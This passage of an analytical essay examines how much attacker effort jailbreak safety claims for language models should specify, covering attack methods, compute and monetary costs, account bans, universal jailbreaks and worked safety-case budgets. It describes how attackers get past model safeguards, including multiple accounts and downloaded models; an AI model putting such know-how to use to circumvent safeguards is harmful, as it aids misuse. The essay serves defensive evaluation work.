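A budget in attempts therefore means little unless the tester names the search method. The claim "This model refuses most of these requests for 200 attempts" could be true for random variations but false for a combined attack. The tester can't correct for the difference with a standard multiplier, because the gain was about 22-fold for one model and attack and far larger for others.

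### Attempts that cost different amounts

Attempts also differ in how much computing they take. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the average computing three attacks had used per request by the time they had succeeded on half of 200 requests. Against Qwen2.5 7B, an attack that picks at random from eight stock disguises needed 22.8 trillion operations, and one in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt needed 38.9 trillion. The third attack, which uses the target's internal calculations to refine a string of text, needed 399.7 trillion. It tests 128 candidate strings at every step, so counting steps greatly understates the computing it uses.

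A defence can also work against one method and fail against another. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The training raised the computing needed by 16% for the stock disguises and 43% for the rewritten prompts. But the string-refining attack reached a 50% success rate within the ten steps allowed only against the version with extra safety training.

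The amount of computing an attack needs can be a misleading measure of a model's resistance, though. The string-refining attack needed 20 times as much computing against the largest Qwen2.5 model tested as against the smallest, while the stock disguises needed only 2.8 times as much. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, and the string-refining attack uses most of its computing to run the target. Most of the 20-fold increase therefore comes from running a bigger model and is weak evidence of how well that model resists each attempt.

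Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, used computing operations as a common measure to compare four families of attack: optimisation, prompts that a model refines, selection from many samples, and genetic search, which alters and recombines prompts over many rounds. Attacks based on prompting tended to be more efficient than those based on optimisation, and were harder to detect. Success depended strongly on the kind of harm, and misinformation was typically the easiest to elicit.

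Wang and colleagues fitted each attack's results with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. In its simplest form, it is

success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−computing/scale)).

A single request with a fixed p follows almost exactly this curve, with a ceiling of 100%, but the curve for a varied list of requests rises more slowly towards the end. Someone who fits a ceiling to the early results may therefore mistake slow progress for a plateau. The fitted curves are reasonable for comparing attacks within the range tested, but poor for forecasting results with a much larger budget. The shape of the curve may also depend on the attack, since Halder and colleagues found that adding a strong enough string to the prompt changed the growth from a power law to an exponential.

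Measures of an attacker's computing leave out work that someone else has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that an attacker who looks up a ready-made jailbreak in a shared list would appear to have used no computing. The paper argues that such jailbreaks have limited value because developers are likely to patch them in newer models, but an attacker needs only one that still works.

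### More capable attackers

An attacker can also use a more capable model to write the prompts. Researchers tested this in 2025 on more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacking model. The researchers derived a formula from these trends that predicts an attack's success from the capability gap between the two models.

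Attack success also correlated with high scores on the social science questions in a standard knowledge test. This may be because these attacks rely on persuasion, but a correlation can't establish that.

If these trends hold, p can rise even if the developer doesn't change the model, because attackers will have more capable models next year. A test with today's best attacking model would then understate the risk. The trends also suggest that human testers will find it harder to jailbreak models more capable than they are, so their failure may become weaker evidence that a model is safe. These trends don't apply directly to the random variations in best-of-N jailbreaking, which take no skill to write.

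### Human attackers and the Redwood study

An older experiment measured the attacker's effort in minutes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had a language model continue short pieces of fiction. They trained a second model, the classifier, to reject any continuation that introduced an injury. Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it further on these examples.

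Before this extra training, a contractor took 20 minutes on average to find an injury that the classifier missed, compared with 44 minutes afterwards. The researchers also built a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. For contractors using the tool, the extra training raised the average time from 13 minutes to 26.

The tool offset most of the gain from training. Contractors with it needed 26 minutes against the improved classifier, only six more than contractors without it had needed against the original. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they followed different rules of thumb.

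On random continuations, the training made little or no difference. The estimated rate at which injuries got past the filter went from 3.0 to 2.2 in 100,000, and Ziegler and colleagues call the rates "not noticeably different". Both estimates are based on two missed injuries among 2,447.

In the Redwood paper, training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a failure, adding 13 minutes with the tool and 24 without. Random failures fell by about a quarter, if they fell at all. These results don't support a commenter's claim, made in an online discussion of why attackers have the advantage, that the paper shows a tenfold drop in random failures adds only a constant amount to the search time. If the original failure rate was as low as estimated, a tenfold drop would have left two or more missed injuries only about 2% of the time.

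The commenter's idea has some basis in fuzzing. In the eight-character example, each extra character makes random success 256 times less likely but adds comparatively little work for the greybox fuzzer, because the fuzzer can detect when it is getting closer. Redwood's contractors had a similar advantage, since they could see the classifier's score and keep the edits that lowered it. An attacker who sees only the same refusal every time can't tell which edits help, and has to rely much more on luck or on insight from elsewhere.

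### Defenders with the same methods

Defenders can use better search methods too, and often before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which also caused concern when people first used them on a large scale. Fuzzers helped attackers find bugs but have since become an important part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually, because developers can find and fix bugs before releasing code. They warn that the transition may be "tumultuous".

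In software, going first is an advantage. Suppose a developer makes a million attempts at the program with 32 flaws and fixes everything she finds. An attacker who then makes a million attempts with the same method can expect to find only about one new flaw. Vlcek objects that a defender who uses the same public model as the attacker finds the same bugs at the same time, which he calls a tie. But only the developer can run the model before the software is released, so she can find those bugs first. Vlcek also observes that different tools find different bugs. This is a bigger problem for the developer, because she has to run every tool that an attacker might choose.

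The defender also has to fix the bugs in time. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. Part of the delay came from having people check the reports before sending them, so that developers wouldn't receive more than they could handle. A faster search does little to shorten this step.

Going first probably helps less with language models. A programmer who properly fixes a bug reduces its p to zero for every search method, but further training usually only makes harmful answers less likely. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tested attacks on models that sort text into categories. Giving the attack more compute steadily raised its success rate, even against models trained on earlier attacks. The results for Qwen3 4B also suggest that training that protects a model against one kind of attack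 can leave it more exposed to another.

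## How much attacker effort a safety claim should specify

If training only makes harmful answers less likely, it can't support the claim that a model "cannot be jailbroken". The argument against that claim has three premises:

- For at least one harmful request, p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is above zero.
- The attacker can keep making attempts.
- An attempt costs very little compared with the harm a success could do.

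If each attempt has a chance p above zero of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, approaches 100% as N grows. If attempts take little effort, someone determined to cause serious harm has a reason to continue until one succeeds. A developer can then claim at most that attackers will probably fail unless their effort exceeds a stated attack budget. Computer security researchers have long measured systems this way. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow their term "work factor", the amount of computing an adversary needs to break in, and argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take too much effort rather than make them impossible.

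Each premise can fail, though, and a developer who can show that one does may be able to make a stronger claim.

### Whether p can be zero

A filter can reduce the chance of getting one exact string to zero, but a model can word the same harmful answer in countless ways. Developers therefore train models called classifiers to separate allowed text from forbidden text, and these classifiers make mistakes. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that every model is vulnerable in principle because training only approximates the boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. That is a good reason to expect p to be above zero for some requests, but it doesn't show how large p is.

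Recently measured success rates are low but not zero. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (AI4I, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on a list of 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts on each model. This rate is an average, and if the attempts were spread over the whole list, each request received only about six, so a few requests could have a much higher p.

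Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, so their success did not depend on a large attack budget.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the capability to help with the harm. In a control case, the developer argues that safeguards stop people from using a capability the model has. A control case needs an attack budget, but an inability case hardly does, because the chance of a useful answer can be close to zero when the model lacks the knowledge, and asking again doesn't supply it.

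### Attempts that get an attacker banned

An attacker can run a fuzzer on their own machine, where nobody else sees the inputs that fail, but when a company hosts a model, every failed jailbreak attempt passes through the company's computers. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial services set quotas and rate limits, and that repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account.

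A rate limit alone achieves little against a patient attacker. One request a minute still allows about 20,000 in two weeks. A ban does more, because the attacker has to replace the account. Suppose each failed attempt has a 2% chance of triggering a ban, so that an account lasts about 50 attempts. If q is the chance of a ban, the chance of succeeding before the ban is roughly

p/(p + q).

If p is one in 10,000, an attacker with one account has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, one with 20 accounts has about a 10% chance, and one with 500 has about a 92% chance. In this case, the number of accounts an attacker can get matters more than the number of requests each account could send.

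Bans also hit innocent users, which limits how strict a ban policy can be. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests and the developer bans accounts after 50 flags, a customer who sends 5,000 ordinary requests will probably lose the account. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block many harmless requests as a precaution, so a blocked request is weak evidence that the user meant harm.

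### Useful answers and long projects

An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Suppose an attempt's chance of success, p, is one in 10,000, and the attacker's automated judge wrongly passes one failed attempt in 1,000. The attacker gets about ten false positives for every real success. An expert could sort through them but would need the model less.

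Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a technique a lower score if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out. That expertise matters less when the attacker can easily test the outputs. Someone who asks for code to break into a program can run it on a copy of that program, but someone who asks for a laboratory procedure needs a laboratory to check it.

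A harmful project may also need many answers. This helps the defender much less if the attacker can retry one step at a time. If a project has five steps, each with a p of 10%, an attacker who can keep each answer and move on needs 50 attempts on average. If the attacker has to start over after any refusal, only one run in 100,000 succeeds.

Questions in a chat are usually of the easier kind, because the attacker keeps every answer. Long tasks that a model carries out on its own can be closer to the harder kind. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and that extending it to longer tasks took days.

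### Units of effort

Given these objections, the number of attempts is an incomplete measure of effort, but there is no agreed replacement. He and colleagues prefer to count requests to the target model, because every attack on a hosted model requires them, the provider restricts them, and anyone can count them. The amount of computation inside a closed model, by contrast, is usually unknown. They count calls to any helper model separately.

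Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer to measure attacker effort in computing operations, which don't depend on the hardware and can be converted into processor time or money. They estimate that a model uses two operations per parameter for each token (a small piece of text) it reads or writes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 3.5 trillion operations to handle 250 tokens.

The unit used to measure effort affects which attack looks most dangerous. In He and colleagues' tests on five models, one attack succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests with 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it relied heavily on a helper model. Random variations needed no helper, but they took 42.5 calls per request and succeeded on 81.3%. An attacker who fears a ban would accept the extra computing in order to make fewer calls to the target, while someone with plenty of accounts but little computing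 might choose random variations.

Money is the easiest unit to compare with an attacker's resources, but prices change. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues paid $9 to make up to 100 attempts at each request on GPT-4o. The $9 seems to cover all 159 requests, since they say it bought a 50% success rate, which they measure over the whole list. That comes to about six cents per request and roughly a tenth of a cent per attempt.

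Attempts on newer models can cost far more. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the non-profit research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks in models from four companies. A universal jailbreak is a way of disguising a request that works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, the researchers found 63 that were universal for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each.

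Multiplying these figures gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The first round of testing alone took 40,000 attempts on each model, so an attempt cost at most about nine cents on Grok and 13 cents on Gemini. At nine cents each, 100 attempts at a single request would cost $9, the same as Hughes and colleagues' whole run.

The comparison is imperfect because Timm and colleagues used longer prompts and set the models to reason at length. A short prompt can still be cheap. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens when Anthropic launched it in June 2026. At those prices, a 100-token prompt and a 100-token refusal cost 0.6 cents. If the model first reasons for 2,000 tokens, that adds ten cents.

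Ten cents is therefore a reasonable round figure for the cost of one attempt on a leading hosted model. Ten thousand attempts would cost $1,000, which is trivial compared with a harm that could kill many people. But $1,000 is a lot to pay for an offensive joke, so the price alone may be enough of a defence against minor harms.

Expert time can cost more than the attempts. CNAS quotes Anthropic as saying that it found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts against safeguards it described in January 2026. If each attempt cost ten cents and testers were paid $100 an hour, the attempts would cost about $20,000 and the testers $170,000. The testers made about 116 attempts an hour, which gives one way to convert between hours and attempts.

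The table converts 100,000 attempts into each unit. The 50 attempts before a ban are an assumption, and the computing is for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Unit | Exchange rate | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 10 cents per attempt | $10,000 |
| Accounts | 50 attempts before a ban | 2,000 accounts |
| Expert time | 116 attempts per hour | about 860 hours |
| Computing | 3.5 trillion operations per attempt | 350 quadrillion operations |

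An attacker needs several of these resources at once, and the one that runs out first limits the number of attempts. For example, an attacker with $10,000, enough for 100,000 attempts, can make only 1,000 if they have just 20 accounts.

### A worked budget

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a novice attacker who has less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. Suppose a developer wants this attacker to have less than a 1% chance of getting one particular harmful answer. At ten cents an attempt, $30,000 buys N = 300,000 attempts. To keep the overall chance of success below 1%, the chance of success on each attempt, p, has to be below about 0.01/N, or 3.3 in 100 million.

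Account bans lower N, the number of attempts an attacker can make. Suppose the developer bans an account after 50 failed attempts, and a new account costs $10. Each batch of 50 attempts then costs $15 instead of $5, so the price per attempt triples and $30,000 buys 100,000 attempts. If identity checks also limit each person to 20 accounts, the attacker can make only 1,000 attempts and spends $300 of the $30,000.

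The last two columns of the table show what a tester would need to support each claim. By the 3N/n limit, the test has to be about 300 times as large as the attack:

| What limits the attacker | Attacker's attempts (N) | Highest acceptable p | Clean attempts needed | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money only | 300,000 | 3.4 in 100 million | 90 million | $9 million |
| Money and bans, with new accounts at $10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | $3 million |
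| A maximum of 20 accounts | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $30,000 |

These costs cover one request and one method of attack, at the price an outside customer pays. A developer pays less to run its own model, but nobody is likely to make 90 million attempts at every request on a list. A limit on accounts makes the claim affordable to test.

It also makes the claim depend on that limit. If p is one in 100,000 and the attacker opens 200 accounts instead of 20, the chance of success rises from 1% to about 10%. The developer therefore has to test the identity checks as well as the model.

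Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the delay from account bans separately. In their example, the people attacking the model don't lose their accounts, because constant bans would slow the test and make its results erratic. Instead, the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. Another team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, and experts estimate the time for illegal methods that the team can't try. If replacing an account took five hours and each account lasted 50 attempts, bans would add six minutes per attempt, or 100 hours over 1,000 attempts.

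Even if a safety claim limits each attacker's chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds grows with the number of attackers. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. A full claim might read: "For each request on this list, an attacker with $30,000 and at most 20 accounts, using any of these methods, has less than a 1% chance of getting an answer that our judge counts as harmful." Estimating the total risk would also require an estimate of how many such attackers there are.

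### Tenfold defences and longer keys

Suppose random variations of a prompt get an answer once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt costs ten cents. An attacker then pays $100 per answer on average. A new filter that stops nine out of ten of the attempts that would have succeeded raises the average to $1,000, and a second, equally good and independent filter raises it to $10,000. These are large improvements, but a novice with $30,000 can still afford the attack.

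VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The safeguards doubled the share of cases in which every attempt failed, from 21% to 43%. If that share kept falling at its average rate between one attempt and 200, an attacker would need about 15 times as many attempts to cancel the gain. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it shows that a visible drop in the attack success rate can correspond to a fairly modest increase in attacker effort.

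Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys, and therefore the work of trying them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. On the same scale, a per-attempt success probability p of one in 10,000 corresponds to about 13 bits, and a defence that cuts p tenfold adds 3.3 bits. Starting from that p, a developer would need about 35 such defences, all independent, to match the 128-bit key.

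The arithmetic is the same in both cases, since independent defences multiply just as bits do. The difference lies in what they cost. An extra bit costs the rightful user almost nothing. An extra filter uses computing and blocks some harmless requests, and it may not be independent, because a disguise that fools one filter can fool the next. A cryptographer also knows exactly how many keys there are, while a developer has to estimate p from tests. (Even the cryptographer has to assume that nobody knows a faster method than trying every key.)

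A hosted model doesn't need to be as hard to break as a 128-bit key, however. Someone who has copied an encrypted file can test keys on their own machines as fast as the hardware allows, but attempts to jailbreak a hosted model have to go through its provider, which can charge for each one. If an attempt costs ten cents and has a one in a billion chance of success, a jailbreak would cost the attacker $100 million on average.

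### Successes that an attacker can use again

An exploit for a software bug works on every vulnerable copy of the program until its owner installs a fix. A best-of-N success is much less useful to an attacker. It gets an answer to only one request, so the attacker has to start a new search for the next one, and the same variation produces another harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A universal jailbreak is closer to an exploit, since one search finds an attack that works on many requests.

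Suppose an attacker's project needs 60 answers. If p is one in 1,000 and an attempt costs ten cents, random variations cost about $100 per answer, or $6,000 in total. If the attacker instead finds a universal jailbreak for $278, the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it works three times in four, each answer then costs about 13 cents. The total is $286, and this approach is cheaper by the third answer. The attacker also gets few refusals after the search, so bans then offer less protection. A budget for one answer is a poor guide to the cost of a whole project, so a claim should give a separate budget for finding a universal jailbreak.

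Unlike random variations, a universal jailbreak gives the developer a specific technique to block once it is known. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer updates its models and filters every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls below what a novice might pay, so the market price is an ongoing check on the safety claim.

A jailbreak is worth less to an attacker the sooner it is fixed. If a novice can use at most three answers a day, as their example assumes, a jailbreak that lasts one day gives three useful answers, while one that lasts a month gives 90. Developers can fix a jailbreak quickly only if they hear about it. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks.

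When an attacker uses random variations, the developer has no single technique to block, because every successful prompt is different. The developer has to either lower p for all variations or detect the long run of failures that comes before each success.

### Models that anyone can download

The parts of the worked budget that involve accounts assume that a company hosts the model. Someone who has downloaded a model can repeat a request without any rate limit or ban. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a developer can't patch copies that people already have. A jailbreak that works on such a copy will therefore keep working on it.

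Attempts can also be very cheap. An attacker who rents a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second for $2 an hour can make about 100,000 attempts in an hour with the model that uses 3.5 trillion operations per attempt. If judging each answer takes ten times as much computing as producing it, the total cost is about $22, compared with $10,000 at ten cents per attempt. For a model 100 times larger, it would be about $2,200.

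An attacker with a copy of the model can also interfere directly with how it produces answers, which works better than repeating requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) put open models at 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An attacker budget measured in attempts through an interface therefore overstates how safe a downloadable model is. Its developer has to argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or that society can withstand the misuse. Clymer and colleagues mention the second argument but leave it outside their safety case.

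### Claims in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in expert time. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months, and the UK government described the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. Every system the institute tested still had some way around its safeguards. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference that may not be visible in a single figure for a model.

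These times are how long the experts took to succeed, not budgets that anyone chose in advance. A single search is also a noisy measurement of the average time to success. If successes come at random at a constant rate, a search that takes seven hours is compatible with an average of about 2 to 280 hours.

In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's safeguards, though they did find narrower ones. Those figures describe how much work the testers did and don't correspond to any particular kind of attacker. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced a stronger automated search method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the model was a different company's, but 1,700 hours of testing with older methods is poor evidence about an attacker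 who has the new one.

The results for GPT-5.5 show even more clearly how much the method matters. In the week of 29 June, Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of techniques on it and another 500 that an experienced tester chose. None was universal. They left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because these take too much computing to run across so many combinations. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards since April, and different testers define "universal" differently. Still, a developer who had only the FAR.AI results would have had no warning of a six-hour jailbreak.

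Timm and colleagues also estimate the minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak when their own search finds none. They again found none for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so they used the rule of three to put the expected number of successes in such a search at no more than three. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak.

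That wording is too strong. The formula gives an average cost, and a lucky attacker can succeed for less. If the average is $14,200, someone who spends a tenth of that has about a 10% chance of success. By the 1% standard in the worked budget, the test supports a claim only against attackers with budgets up to about $140. The $14,200 figure is also the same for every combination of model and field without a success, even though the models' prices differ, so it seems to reflect the size of the test more than the strength of any one model.

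The estimated price of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on the assumed attacker. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24, which is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The full report gives $206 for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests before testing the promising ones on about 100, and $954 for one who runs the full test on every candidate. Both of the full report's estimates also account for near-identical jailbreaks. The models rank in the same order under all three estimates, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular attacker could afford to break one.

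Company documents vary in how much they specify. The Opus 4.6 system card reports the number of attempts, the setting and the safeguards behind its figures, which makes them more useful than a single success rate. In a coding environment, it reports no successes in 200 attempts. If all of those attempts had been at one target, the rule of three would still allow a per-attempt success probability p as high as 1.5%.

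Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states in its summary that the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". Critical is the top level of a draft scale that combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A technique that takes months of specialist work gets the lowest score for ease of discovery, but the scale doesn't specify an attack budget. A reader can't tell from the summary sentence alone how hard anyone looked for such a jailbreak. The card describes the internal and external robustness tests in a separate section, and the claim would be more informative if it included the size of those tests.

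A dispute in June 2026 showed what can happen without an agreed standard. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly jailbroke it. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public, then later redeployed it. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow, while the government stressed the credibility of the partner that had reported it. CNAS blames the lack of a settled process for judging severity. If Anthropic had stated beforehand how much attacker effort its safeguards could withstand, both sides could have checked whether the jailbreak took less, though this would not have settled how dangerous the model's answers were.

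### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues' example comes closest to basing the budget on the attacker. Their novice has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. These figures come from a hypothetical threat model, and a real developer would need experts to justify its own.

They don't set a single number of hours that safeguards must withstand. Instead, they ask how much the extra time reduces the expected harm. Testers record how long they take to get each harmful request answered. Let E(r) be the time needed to get around the safeguards for r requests, and let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards. Then

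chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them.

Suppose a project needs 60 answers, and an attacker can get three a day from an unprotected model. The project takes 20 days. If safeguards add a day per answer, it takes 80. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 20 days but only one in 20 for 80 days, the safeguards cut the number who finish by a factor of ten. The developer multiplies the fraction who finish by the number of attempts expected each year and the damage from each success, then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. It compares the result with a limit it has set.

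The estimate must stay valid after release, when far more people are looking for jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing and promises to correct any dangerous weakness within a month, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects.

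They admit that the month is arbitrary and that the inputs to such a model are very uncertain. The argument is also hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. If an attacker needs three answers instead of 60, an extra day per answer is only a small deterrent, and the harm may happen long before the month is over.
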